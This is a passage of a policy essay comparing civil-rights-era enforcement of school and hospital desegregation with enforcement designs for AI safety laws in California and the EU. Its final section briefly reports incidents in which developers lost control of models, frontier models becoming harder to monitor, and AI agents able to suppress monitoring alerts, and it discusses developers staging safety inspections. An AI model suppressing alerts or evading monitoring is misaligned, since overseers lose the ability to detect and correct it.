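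### The price of giving up token desegregation

Cascio and colleagues used the first estimate to calculate the cost of moving an average district beyond token desegregation. If $100 per pupil lowers the chance that a district stays at token desegregation by 8.4 percentage points, lowering it by 100 points takes about 12 times as much, or $1,200 per pupil. That was 72% of average spending per pupil in the early 1960s. White-controlled boards were apparently willing to forgo a great deal of money to avoid sending a few more Black children to white schools.

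The calculation assumes that the twelfth $100 would have had the same effect as the first. Few districts were offered anything close to $1,200, so the data can't be used to test this. The boards least committed to segregation probably desegregated first, and the rest might have held out for much more money.

The estimate of 8.4 points is also imprecise. Its standard error gives a 90% confidence interval from about 1 point to about 16, which corresponds to a price between roughly $630 and $10,000. A simpler analysis, which did not correct for changes in enrolment after desegregation began, found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The finding that districts moved into the 2% to 6% band is statistically stronger.

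The $1,200 also covers one year's grant and one year's policy. A board that expected the grant to continue would have weighed several years of money against several years of desegregation. If a board expected HEW to overlook violations, it would have treated a $300 grant as less than $300 at risk, and the true price was then higher. The general size of the figure has some support, however. It is equivalent to a fall of about 1.6% in house prices, and research on Atlanta in the 1960s found that prices fell by 1.4% after a similar change in the racial mix of the local high school.

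### Hospitals that signed and stayed segregated

Title VI also applied to hospitals, but at first it worked badly. HEW asked hospitals to sign Form 441, a legally enforceable agreement not to separate patients or treat them differently because of race. Officials rarely checked whether hospitals kept to it.

Between July and October 1965, staff of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights visited 39 hospitals in the South and nearby states. Of these, 37 had signed an assurance. Two of the 39 had largely desegregated before the Act and 11 had made significant changes since, but the other 26 still discriminated, according to Anderson and colleagues. In Richmond, Virginia, one hospital complex still used a building across the street for Black patients only.

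The assurance was therefore useless as a measure of desegregation. Hospitals that refused to sign did not always lose their funding either. Selma Baptist Hospital in Alabama admitted no Black patients and would not sign. One state agency stopped sending patients there, but Alabama's welfare programme, which had also refused to promise compliance, kept paying for the hospital's white patients.

Some hospitals instead explained segregation away or hid it. In a September 1965 speech, which Smith quotes, the HEW official James Quigley recalled a hospital that had no Black babies in its nursery and said that all the Black mothers preferred to keep their babies in their rooms. Another hospital took the "Colored" and "White" signs off its toilets, but fitted locks and gave keys only to white staff. A third mixed Black and white patients while a review team visited, then separated them again once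 the team had left town.

### The Medicare campaign of 1966

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, was due to start on 1 July 1966. It covered 19 million people and could pay only hospitals that complied with Title VI. Hospitals expected to submit plans and then desegregate very gradually, according to an interview published by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance.

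On 4 March, the Public Health Service (1966) wrote to hospital administrators and gave them until 15 March to return a new assurance and a questionnaire. Knowingly giving a false answer was a crime. Each hospital had to count its patients by race that day and state how many of its rooms, wards and floors held only white patients, only Black patients, or both. It also had to estimate the non-white share of the population it served and list its doctors by race.

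The guidelines sent with the letter anticipated many of the usual excuses:

- A declaration of open admissions might not be enough. If the patients' racial mix differed significantly from the local population's, the hospital had to find out why and correct any discrimination.
- Staff could not ask patients whether they were willing to share a room with someone of another race, or transfer patients to get round the rules.
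- A hospital could not reject a Black doctor because he did not belong to a medical society that excluded Black members.
- "Custom" or "preference" did not excuse a dining room that only non-white people used.
- A hospital that had recently stopped discriminating had to tell the people it used to exclude.

The second rule, which barred hospitals from asking patients for their preferences, differed sharply from HEW's policy for schools. HEW still accepted school boards' freedom-of-choice plans, which left desegregation to families' preferences.

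HEW had too few inspectors, so its secretary, John Gardner, asked for volunteers from across the federal government. More than 1,000 came forward, including tax accountants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They checked whether each patient got the first available bed, whether Black doctors could admit patients, and whether the patients' racial mix matched the area's. Smith reports that officials did 4,142 compliance reviews between 1 March and 1 July. One North Carolina town with a white hospital and a Black one sent a telegram asking how to comply. The reply was "Merge", and the town quickly turned the Black hospital into a nursing home.

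In April, officials estimated that only 25% of Southern hospitals, with 11% of the region's beds, complied. *Conditions of Participation* (Sanford, 2023) reports that by 1 July, over 70% of Southern hospitals and more than 90% nationwide were officially in compliance. By January 1968, more than 3,000 hospitals had changed their policies and practices to comply with Title VI.

Counts of the holdouts vary, perhaps because some include only hospitals that had applied for Medicare. Smith counts 130 uncertified hospitals on the day the programme began. Anderson and colleagues report that 214 Southern hospitals gave up all federal funding rather than integrate. HEW seldom had to cut off a hospital's existing funding, and had done so to only 12 hospitals by January 1968.

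### What certification missed

Inspectors encountered the same tricks that Quigley had described. Hospitals hid segregation signs under pictures and posed patients to make wards look integrated, which Sanford says people called the "HEW shuffle". Local residents and hospital workers helped to expose this because they also saw the wards when inspectors weren't there.

Within months of the main campaign, the government closed the office that had run it. The new Office for Civil Rights relied heavily on complaints and made only 300 hospital visits in 1971. A public health official later told Congress that some Mississippi hospitals had moved beds before an announced visit to look fully integrated for a day or two.

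In 1972, Congress's audit office found that hospitals had virtually ended overt discrimination. But private hospitals in the cities it examined routinely denied admitting rights to Black doctors, whose patients were mostly Black. Five private hospitals in Atlanta and Birmingham, all certified for Medicare, had admitted 442 white patients and 12 Black ones, according to the auditors.

Researchers disagree about whether the campaign saved lives. In a 2006 study of Mississippi, Almond, Chay and Greenstone found that deaths among Black babies aged one to 11 months fell much faster in counties with a certified hospital. They concluded that desegregation had saved thousands of lives. But Anderson and colleagues looked at 403 counties in five states and found that infant deaths had been falling before certification among both Black and white babies. Once they allowed for changes common to all counties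 in a given year, certification had no detectable benefit.

Their estimate is precise enough to rule out more than a small effect from the timing of certification. Black infant mortality in these states fell from 45.7 deaths per 1,000 births in 1965 to 31.3 in 1973, and access to a certified hospital could account for less than 3% of that fall. They also found little sign that access led more Black mothers to give birth in hospital.

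This is stronger evidence than the Mississippi study, which did not separate the effect of certification from the general downward trend. But 335 of the 403 counties had access by 1967, so the comparison depends heavily on the minority that gained it later. Hospitals that held out for years may have changed less in practice than those that complied quickly. The method would also miss a benefit that reached every county at once. The results for babies may not apply to the older patients Medicare covered. Anderson and colleagues cite research on the Mississippi Delta that linked certified hospitals to 35% fewer pneumonia deaths among older non-white people.

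### Why did hospitals move faster than schools?

Hospitals had more to lose than school districts, which could refuse their new grants and keep running on their existing budgets. A hospital that refused Medicare risked losing its older patients, and the doctors who treated them, to a certified competitor. Smith writes that almost any hospital without Medicare certification would have gone bankrupt within six months.

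White patients also had fewer ways to avoid integration than white parents did, because nearby hospitals faced the same requirement. Parents could move their children to private academies, which were exempt from Title VI unless they took federal money. Integration could also save a hospital money, since it no longer needed two sets of wards. But it hurt Black hospitals, which now had to compete for patients with larger, richer institutions, and 49 Black hospitals closed between 1964 and 1984.

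The standard was also clearer for hospitals than for schools. An inspector could walk through a ward and see whether Black and white patients shared rooms, while a school official had to compare this year's percentage with last year's, often without knowing how many Black pupils the district had. Hospitals had to desegregate fully from the start, whereas school boards could see from the 1966 targets how little desegregation would be enough.

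The timing helped as well. Every hospital faced the same deadline and received no Medicare money until officials certified it. The government also planned to take Medicare patients to federal hospitals if local ones refused to comply, so a large local hospital could not assume that officials would have to give in. President Johnson received a daily report on the hospitals that still did not comply.

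The hospital campaign had all these advantages at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. White Southerners may also have minded a few days in a shared ward less than years in a shared classroom, in which case the same pressure would have achieved less in schools.

Title VI also covered nursing homes, but Medicare paid for little of their care. Most of their public money came through Medicaid, the state-run programme for poor people, and many homes considered its rates too low. A home that admitted Black residents risked losing white residents who paid their own bills. State officials had little reason to press homes to integrate, because more Black residents on Medicaid would have increased the state's costs.

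Nursing homes also escaped the intensive inspections of 1966, partly because federal officials thought of them as people's homes. In 1985, older white people were still 1.36 times as likely as older Black people to live in one. 86% of residents of one race would have had to move to spread residents evenly by race across the country's nursing homes, compared with 61% for hospital patients. An official told Smith that the government had effectively enforced only one change, requiring homes to replace racial restrictions in their promotional materials with a statement that they admitted people of any race.

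## What made court orders work after 1966?

School boards that disliked the federal desegregation guidelines could escape them by asking a judge for a more lenient order. In Louisiana alone, 20 boards quickly obtained orders that differed greatly from the guidelines. The Fifth Circuit set out to stop this in *United States v. Jefferson County Board of Education* (1966).

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for six states from Florida to Texas, was reviewing desegregation plans from seven districts in Alabama and Louisiana. Under plans that lower courts had approved, 110 of the districts' 59,361 Black pupils, about one in 540, attended formerly white schools.

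Judge John Minor Wisdom wrote that courts in the circuit should give "great weight" to HEW's guidelines and make few exceptions. A school board would then face much the same standard whether it dealt with a judge or with HEW. A board could not avoid that standard by refusing federal money, because the Civil Rights Act let the Attorney General sue it anyway.

Boards had also relied on a 1955 ruling from South Carolina, which said that the Constitution forbids segregation but does not require integration. On that reading, a board could comply by no longer turning Black children away, even if fear kept all of them from applying. Ten years later, Clarendon County, where the case began, still had completely segregated schools. Judge Wisdom rejected this reading. He held that districts that had segregated by law had to reorganise their schools into a single system, and that "the only school desegregation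 plan that meets constitutional standards is one that works". This was an outcome test, which judges a plan by its results.

Wisdom acknowledged two reasons why the courts had achieved so little in twelve years. Most judges knew too little about running schools to ask a board the right questions. They were also reluctant to use their main means of enforcement, punishment for contempt of court, against people who had agreed to serve on a school board. The guidelines gave judges a detailed standard that education specialists had already worked out.

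The full Fifth Circuit adopted the ruling with some changes on 29 March 1967, and other cases soon followed it. *United States v. Montgomery County Board of Education Appendix Vol. 2* shows that families in Montgomery, Alabama, asked for a matching order on 11 April. By July, a judge had put the schools of Jackson, Mississippi, under the same terms, according to the *Singleton v Jackson Municipal School District Appendix*.

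### The test in Green

*Jefferson* bound only the courts of one circuit, and even there a board could keep a freedom-of-choice plan. In April 1968, HEW told districts to replace any such plan that had not ended their dual systems, according to the Gerald R. Ford Library's *Busing Background Book*. The Supreme Court made a similar demand a month later in *Green v. County School Board of New Kent County*. Under *Green*, a case works roughly like this:

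1. The board proposes a plan and has to show that it promises meaningful and immediate progress.
2. The judge compares the plan with any feasible alternatives.
3. If an alternative looks more effective, the board has a heavy burden to explain why it prefers its own plan. The judge may treat that preference as a sign of bad faith.
4. The judge keeps the case open and checks how the plan performs until state-imposed segregation has completely gone.

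New Kent's plan failed this test because the board could have sent children in the eastern half of the county to one school and those in the western half to the other. Desegregation under free choice had also stalled. The number of Black pupils at the formerly white school rose from 35 to 111 in the plan's second year, but only to 115 in its third.

The board argued that opening both schools to everyone was enough, and that the Court could rule against it only by reading the Constitution as requiring "compulsory integration". The justices replied that opening the schools was only the start of their inquiry. They allowed freedom of choice only where no faster way to desegregate was reasonably available.

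The new burden of proof mattered as much as the outcome test. Ten years before *Green*, Black families in Birmingham had lost because they couldn't prove why the board had ignored their applications. After *Green*, a board that gave no explanation would lose. Boards also found it hard to defend their results. In *Walker v. County School Board of Brunswick County Virginia*, a later case, nobody seriously argued that another free-choice plan had worked.

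### Complying during the appeal

A school board could still delay desegregation by asking a court for more time. In July 1969, the Fifth Circuit ordered 33 Mississippi districts to produce new plans for that autumn. On 28 August it postponed the plans until December, according to a U.S. Supreme Court opinion by Justice Hugo Black. The Justice Department itself had asked for the delay. Karst, in *Alexander v. Holmes County Board of Education 396 U.S. 19 (1969)*, links the request to Richard Nixon's successful presidential campaign, in which he had criticised the Supreme Court as too rigid about school segregation.

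In *Alexander v. Holmes County*, the U.S. Supreme Court told the districts to end their dual systems "at once". A lower court could consider objections to the order, but only while the districts were obeying it. The justices heard the case on 23 October and decided it six days later, in an unsigned opinion of about two pages.

Before *Alexander*, schools usually stayed segregated while a case went on, so a board gained from every appeal, even one it expected to lose. After the ruling, a board that appealed would have to run integrated schools in the meantime.

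The U.S. Supreme Court soon split over how literally to take "at once". In *Carter v. West Feliciana Parish Sch. Bd* (1970), two justices thought courts could allow up to about eight weeks for a change to take effect, which four others called a retreat. Even eight weeks was much shorter than Nashville's twelve years.

### Neighbourhood zones in Charlotte

Zoning would have integrated New Kent because Black and white families lived throughout the county. In a city with segregated neighbourhoods, a school board could draw attendance zones without mentioning race and leave most schools nearly as segregated as before.

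The schools of Charlotte and surrounding Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, had more than 84,000 pupils, of whom 29% were Black. A court had approved their attendance zones in 1965. Four years later, about 14,000 of the 24,000 Black pupils attended schools that were at least 99% Black.

After *Green*, the district judge asked the board for a better plan. The board submitted two, which he accepted only as temporary measures. When the third was due, it asked for three more months. The judge refused, and the board handed in a partly finished plan. In December 1969 he appointed John Finger, an expert in school administration, to write one instead.

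The board and Finger agreed on most of the changes to the high schools but not on the elementary schools. The board redrew the zones but left more than half of the Black children in nine schools that were 86% to 100% Black. Finger grouped each of nine inner-city Black schools with two or three white suburban ones. Buses would take Black children to the suburbs for grades one to four and white children to the inner city for grades five and six. Every elementary school would then be 9% to 38% Black.

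In *Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the judge's order to use Finger's plan. It held that a judge has broad power to impose a plan when a school board fails to offer an acceptable one. The Court added that a plan "is not acceptable simply because it appears to be neutral", since the board's past decisions about where to build schools might have kept the races apart. If a plan left some schools with pupils of mainly one race, the board had to show that discrimination was not the cause.

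The district judge had used the system's overall ratio of 71% white to 29% Black as a target for each school. The justices accepted this as a starting point but would not have allowed it as a fixed quota. They also allowed busing, unless the journey was long enough to harm children's health or education. Elementary pupils in Charlotte would travel about seven miles, in no more than 35 minutes. Previously, 23,600 pupils had travelled an average of 15 miles each way, in trips of more than an hour.

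### How courts supervised a district

The Civil Rights Act let the Justice Department sue school districts in the name of the United States, with far more money and lawyers than the NAACP had. Before that, lawsuits depended on local families, and nobody filed one to integrate a Mississippi grade school until 1963, according to The Nation's *‘Brown v. Board of Education’ Didn’t End Segregation, Big Government Did*. As more districts desegregated voluntarily, the Justice Department and the NAACP concentrated on suing those that had not done enough.

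Courts also began to collect figures. The order that followed *Jefferson* required boards to report each year, by race, how many pupils had applied to each school, how many the board had refused and why, and how many had enrolled. From 1968, HEW's surveys recorded enrolment by race at individual schools and included every district under a court order. A judge could therefore compare a board's promises with its enrolment without waiting for another family to complain.

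A board that mixed only its pupils could still keep schools that everyone recognised as Black or white. In *Green* the Supreme Court listed five other things that had marked the two systems in New Kent: faculty, staff, transport, extracurricular activities and buildings. In *Birdie Mae Davis et al., Appellants* (1968), the Fifth Circuit likewise required the school board in Mobile, Alabama, to integrate faculties, facilities and activities. The board later argued that the Constitution required it to assign teachers without regard to race, so a judge could not order a particular racial mix. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Swann*.

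They also told judges to watch where boards built and closed schools. Some boards had closed schools that were about to become mixed and opened new ones in white suburbs, far from Black neighbourhoods. The order in Jackson already covered school construction.

This kind of supervision took a great deal of work. The Charlotte judge issued nearly 20 orders, and the Fifth Circuit heard 166 school desegregation appeals in less than ten months from December 1969. The measures that made the orders work also depended on one another. An outcome test is hard to apply without enrolment figures, and those figures would have achieved little in Birmingham in 1958, when families had to prove the board's motive.

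### Counting the change

For most of the first decade after *Brown*, almost no Black children in the South went to school with white children. Five years after the ruling, 40 of North Carolina's 300,000 Black pupils did, according to The Nation. The table shows how quickly this changed after 1964. The first column of percentages comes from the Fifth Circuit up to 1965 and from The Nation after that. The other two columns are averages across the districts that Cascio and colleagues studied.

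| Autumn | Black pupils in school with whites, 11 states | Black pupils in all-Black schools, average district | Black pupils who would have to move to balance every school, average district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1.17% | – | – |
| 1964 | 2.25% | 99% | – |
| 1965 | 6.01% | – | – |
| 1968 | Nearly a third (by 1969) | 59% | 72% |
| 1970 | – | 5% | 25% |
| 1973 | As many as 90% | – | – |
| 1976 | – | 2% | 20% |

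The first measure counts every Black child whose school has any white pupils, so it can make a district look more integrated than it is. Suppose a district has two schools, one with 90 Black and 10 white pupils and the other with 10 Black and 90 white. The measure would count all 100 Black children. Yet if the district moved only Black pupils, it would have to move 80 of them to give both schools the same mix.

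The last column, which researchers call the dissimilarity index, measures that imbalance but also has a weakness. If most white families leave a district and the few remaining white students are spread evenly across its schools, the index is low even though Black children have few white classmates.

The first column counts pupils across all 11 former Confederate states, but the other two leave out Mississippi and Texas. Those two also give a small rural district as much weight as a large city, so they describe a typical district better than a typical Black child's experience.

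### Courts or Congress?

The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts had been ineffective, partly because lawyers had to sue one district at a time. Jack Greenberg, who ran many of those cases for the NAACP, agreed that HEW had put more Black children in school with whites than his side's "retail lawsuits" had. Wisdom wrote in 1966 that "the courts acting alone have failed". He attributed the rise in 1964 to the Civil Rights Act and the rise in 1965 to HEW's guidelines.

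Other researchers give the courts most of the credit. Christine Rossell and David Armor wrote in 1996 that the pattern of one-race schools began to change after *Green* and changed faster after *Swann*. Another group argued that cities could not have integrated without busing. But much of this research concentrates on large urban districts and starts in 1968, so it misses the years when HEW was most active and covers those when the courts became stricter and the Nixon administration more lenient.

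The figures from Cascio and colleagues cover those earlier years and include small districts. Nearly all the districts that were still fully segregated in 1964 had begun at least token desegregation by 1966, while the share under court order rose much less. By 1976, just under half of the districts had never been under a court order, and all of those had desegregated at least partly. This is good evidence that Congress and HEW got most districts to start desegregating.

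The evidence on how far districts desegregated suggests a larger role for the courts. In the average district, the share of Black pupils in all-Black schools fell by 40 percentage points between 1964 and 1968, and by another 54 points in the next two years. The second fall came after *Green* and *Alexander*, when Nixon was already backing away from cutting off funds. But HEW's 1968 guidelines had also set a deadline of autumn 1969, so the fall can't be attributed entirely to the courts.

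*Swann* came too late to explain most of the fall in segregation, which had happened by 1970. The exception was large districts, where segregation fell noticeably after that year. This makes sense, since cities with segregated neighbourhoods needed busing more.

Comparing districts under court order with those that were not would be misleading, because the NAACP often filed its early lawsuits where it expected to win, while later lawsuits targeted the most stubborn boards. Districts with a large share of Black pupils resisted longer and were more likely to come under court order. By 1970, however, these districts were not much more segregated than others, which suggests the orders worked.

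Once *Green* had made free-choice plans so hard to defend, a school board that had never been sued might still adopt a better plan to avoid a lawsuit it expected to lose. Cascio and colleagues would count that district as voluntary. Judges and officials also influenced each other. HEW based its first guidelines on existing court orders, and the Fifth Circuit then used the revised guidelines to make its own orders stricter. When HEW later neglected its duty to withhold money from segregated districts, a court ordered it to resume enforcement in *Adams v. Richardson* (NC Anchor's *Busing in North Carolina*).

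### Teachers and suburbs

Many Black teachers and principals lost their jobs because of desegregation. In 1965, Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi had 30,500 Black teachers, none of whom worked alongside a white teacher. When a board merged a Black school with a white school, it needed only one principal and often fewer teachers, and many boards dismissed or demoted the Black staff. In December 1969, after many Black teachers had already gone, the Fifth Circuit told boards to use objective standards to choose whom to dismiss from among all their staff. Boards also had to offer vacancies to qualified teachers they had displaced before recruiting anyone of a different race.

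The boards could present these dismissals as a result of obeying the court. An order that measured only which schools pupils attended would have missed them, which is another reason the list in *Green* was useful.

White families could also leave. In *Jefferson*, Wisdom had noted that some determined opponents were moving to the suburbs and that white children were leaving for private schools. How far a family had to move to avoid a desegregation plan depended on district boundaries. Charlotte's district covered 550 square miles, including the suburbs, so a family had to move out of the county. In many Northern cities, moving a few miles into a separate suburban district was enough.

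Most of Detroit's pupils were Black, so no plan limited to the city could produce many integrated schools. A federal judge therefore proposed a plan that would also cover 53 suburban districts. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected it 5–4, holding that a court could not order a remedy across district lines unless discrimination by the state or by one of the districts had caused the segregation between them.

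Two years earlier, in the Emporia case, the Court had stopped a Virginia town from drawing a new boundary that would have hindered desegregation. *Milliken* protected most existing boundaries. The majority had a principled reason, since nobody had proved that the suburban districts had done anything wrong. But the ruling limited the outcome test to results within one district, and families who could afford to move could choose their district.

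### After supervision ended

The justices never intended supervision to be permanent. They said in *Swann* that once a district had fully desegregated, it need not adjust its schools every year as families moved. Congress enacted a similar rule in the U.S. Code's *Transportation of students*. A judge could order further changes only if officials had deliberately caused new segregation.

Judges returned to the list in *Green* to decide whether a district was ready for release from court supervision. The memo *Green factors* (1992) summarises the Supreme Court's ruling that year on DeKalb County, Georgia. Under that ruling, judges were to review six factors and ask whether the district had removed the remains of segregation as far as practicable and had obeyed court orders in good faith. Release thus depended partly on past conduct, but a district did not have to show that its schools would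 stay integrated.

Many court orders did not have a lasting effect. In *Brown Fades* (2012), Sean Reardon and colleagues studied more than 200 medium-sized and large districts that courts had released from their desegregation orders between 1991 and 2009. After release, segregation in these districts rose gradually relative to districts still under court order. The increase was larger in the South, in elementary schools and in districts that had been well integrated before release.

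The comparison with districts still under supervision makes it less likely that the rise in segregation after release only reflected a national trend. It can't fully rule out that courts released districts where segregation was about to rise anyway. Because the increase was gradual, a check in the first year after release would have found little change.

Charlotte's case lasted from January 1965 to April 2002, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg County Board of Education*. The district stopped busing in 2001, and NC Anchor now describes the district's schools as among the most segregated in the country.

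In 2024, Reardon and the sociologist Ann Owens reported that segregation between Black and white pupils in the 100 largest American districts had risen by 64% since 1988, though it was still well below the level before *Brown*. They identified the end of court supervision and the growth of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, as important causes.

Districts that want to stay integrated but are not under a court order also now have much less freedom to consider race when assigning pupils. Judges had once ordered school boards in the South to do this, but in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against school systems that used a pupil's race to decide who got a place at an oversubscribed school.

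## Which enforcement designs could bind AI developers?

By 1971, a Southern school board had to desegregate at once, show a judge that its plan worked, and justify any school that was still all Black. Hospitals had faced more pressure in 1966, because they received no Medicare money until federal officials certified them. AI safety laws contain weak versions of some of those features and lack others. On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced bills that would add several of these features.

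### AB 1 and SB 27

AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would expand SB 53, a disclosure law, to also regulate what developers do. Most of the bill's details in this table come from her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The computing threshold comes from Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), a commentary by a supporter of the bill.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
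|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Heavier duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Risk assessment | Developer follows its own framework | Developer must assess catastrophic risk before internal use and before release |
| Outside check | None required | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside large developers |
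| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk | 24 hours; one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Emergency orders | None | Office of Emergency Services can issue them, for example to contain an incident |

AB 1 would also require reports of incidents like those of summer 2026, when developers lost control of their models. Mowshowitz adds that the catastrophic risks covered by the bill include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems.

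SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would limit the computing power the largest developers can devote to recursive self-improvement. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it targets the five fastest-moving developers and that the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. Developers would also publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Outsiders would verify the figures, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would also set minimum spending on safety and security and make developers wait before using a new model for AI research, according to Mowshowitz.

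Neither bill is law, and legislators may rewrite both. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Attorney General Rob Bonta is co-sponsoring both bills. The wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

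### Deadlines

In 1969 the Supreme Court took away most of the benefit of delay by making school boards integrate while they appealed. AB 1 could have a similar effect because it requires an assessment before a developer uses or releases a model, so a developer that was late with the assessment would have to hold back the model. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes its transparency report three weeks late risks a fine but can keep selling the model in the meantime.

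Developers would then have a reason to dispute when the duty begins. A company could call a new model an update, or say that staff who try out a half-trained model are not yet "using" it because they are still training it. Legislators could reduce these disputes by tying the duty to an event that leaves a record, such as the first time anyone outside the training team runs the model.

Under the one-hour reporting deadline, the people who need to stop the incident would also have to write the report, and they may not yet know which systems the model has reached. A company could also send a nearly empty notice on time and add nothing later. The law could require a few basic facts within the hour and a full account within days.

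### Results that outsiders can measure

Judges could apply the outcome test in *Green* because they had enrolment figures for each school. SB 27's monthly computing reports would give California comparable figures, since evaluators could check what a developer reported against its computers' records.

A developer could still label its experiments favourably. An experiment that teaches a model to find flaws in software might make the model both safer and more capable, and the developer would prefer to count it as reducing risk. A cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement also becomes looser as a company grows. Under a 20% cap, for example, a developer that doubled its total computing power could double the amount it used for this work. Mowshowitz says that an OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon supports parts of SB 27 but has doubts about capping shares.

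A more basic objection is that a developer could stay under the cap on computing power and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon. The racial mix of schools was part of what the courts wanted to change, whereas computing power is only indirectly related to the harm that legislators fear. Safety itself is much harder to measure. The EU requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, which is closer to an outcome test, but someone still has to decide how much mitigation is enough.

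### The burden of proof

Under SB 53, the Attorney General must prove that a developer broke the law, usually with evidence the developer holds. The EU puts more of the burden on developers, since those that have not signed the Code of Practice must show that they comply in some other way. AB 1 would move California in this direction, because a developer that had done no assessment would be in breach even if nobody could show that its model was dangerous.

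A developer trying to evade the law would probably submit a very long assessment full of tests it expected to pass. A reviewer could spend months on it without learning about the tests the developer left out.

Developers could reasonably object that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use, so a strict burden of proof would amount to a ban. *Green* suggests a lighter burden. New Kent's board had to explain why it preferred free choice to an alternative that looked more effective, but it did not have to show that its plan was perfect. A regulator could similarly ask a developer why it had not run a test or adopted a safeguard that a competitor already used. The developer might have a good answer, for example that the safeguard doesn't work on its type of model.

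### Permission to release

Developers want to sell their models, so permission to sell could give a regulator the kind of leverage that Medicare money gave over hospitals. Neither the American state laws nor the EU AI Act uses permission this way. The EU can restrict or recall a model, but a developer does not need the AI Office's approval before putting one on the market. The federal review that began in June 2026 can take place before release, but the administration has not published its criteria.

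California has had some leverage of this kind over OpenAI. KQED links the company's restructuring as a for-profit business to an agreement with Attorney General Bonta. But a company needs approval only once to restructure, while it releases new models every few months.

If developers needed permission for each release, some would stage their inspections, as hospitals did when they posed patients to make wards look integrated. A developer could show inspectors a cautious version of its model and later change the instructions or remove a filter. It could also keep its most capable model for internal use. AB 1 would partly prevent this because its assessments cover internal use, and evaluators working inside the company could see what happened after the inspection.

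The most serious drawback of a permit system is the power it gives officials. An official who can stop any release can favour one company or punish another for criticising the government. Published criteria, a time limit on decisions and a right of appeal would reduce that danger. A time limit would also let through some models that inspectors had not finished checking, so the state would need enough inspectors to finish on time.

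### How large does a fine have to be?

A regulator that relies on fines has to find a violation and prove it. Suppose it does so with probability *p* and then imposes a fine *F*. A company that cares only about money will expect to lose *p* × *F*, so the fine deters it only if *p* × *F* exceeds its gain from breaking the rule.

If releasing a model early is worth $100 million and the chance of a penalty is one half, the fine must exceed $200 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. The table shows how the required fine changes with the chance of a penalty. Its last column gives the worldwide turnover at which the EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would equal the required fine.

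| Chance of a penalty | Fine must exceed | Turnover at which 3% equals that fine |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $111 million | $3.7 billion |
| 50% | $200 million | $6.7 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $33 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $333 billion |

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small for this case. If a company had a 50% chance of being fined, that maximum would deter it only if it stood to gain less than $500,000 from the violation. California would have to prove more than 200 separate violations to impose a large enough fine. New York and Illinois, which allow fines of $3 million for each violation after the first, would each have to prove 68.

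If the Commission imposed the EU's maximum fine in full, the early release would be unprofitable for a company with turnover above $6.7 billion. A company with $1 billion in turnover would face a fine of at most about $30 million, so the same release would still be profitable.

Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI is under a different law with even smaller fines. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Reaching $200 million would take 40,000 violations by each. But the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. If a court took back the whole $100 million gain, the fine would need to exceed $100 million instead of $200 million. Boone reports that the state is also asking the judge to order changes to the company's practices, which may matter more to OpenAI than either payment.

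The formula leaves out bad publicity and legal costs, which deter violations, and delay, which weakens the effect of a fine that arrives three years after the release. Many managers would also obey the law without doing this calculation. But the formula shows why inspection matters, because doubling the chance of a penalty deters a company as much as doubling the fine.

Medicare succeeded in desegregating hospitals partly because every hospital that wanted the money had to apply, so officials did not have to find the ones that were breaking the rules. A developer that needed permission to release a model would likewise have to come forward, although an inspector might still miss a danger in the model.

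### Enforcement by December 2026

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office wrote the requests as if companies had already worked out whether their models posed systemic risks and had prepared their documents. Companies with systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks.

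In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

These questions cover much of what a regulator would need to know, but the answers come from the companies. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged that the Commission follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results for itself.

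American states acted at about the same time. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states, including Iowa, demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. His office is still monitoring whether developers comply with SB 53, according to White.

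The lawsuit may unintentionally persuade other developers that it is safer to publish less. Boone reports that the complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The state was right to use the best evidence it had. A strong duty to report incidents would weaken the incentive to stay silent, because silence would also carry a legal risk.

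### Who should check, and against what standard?

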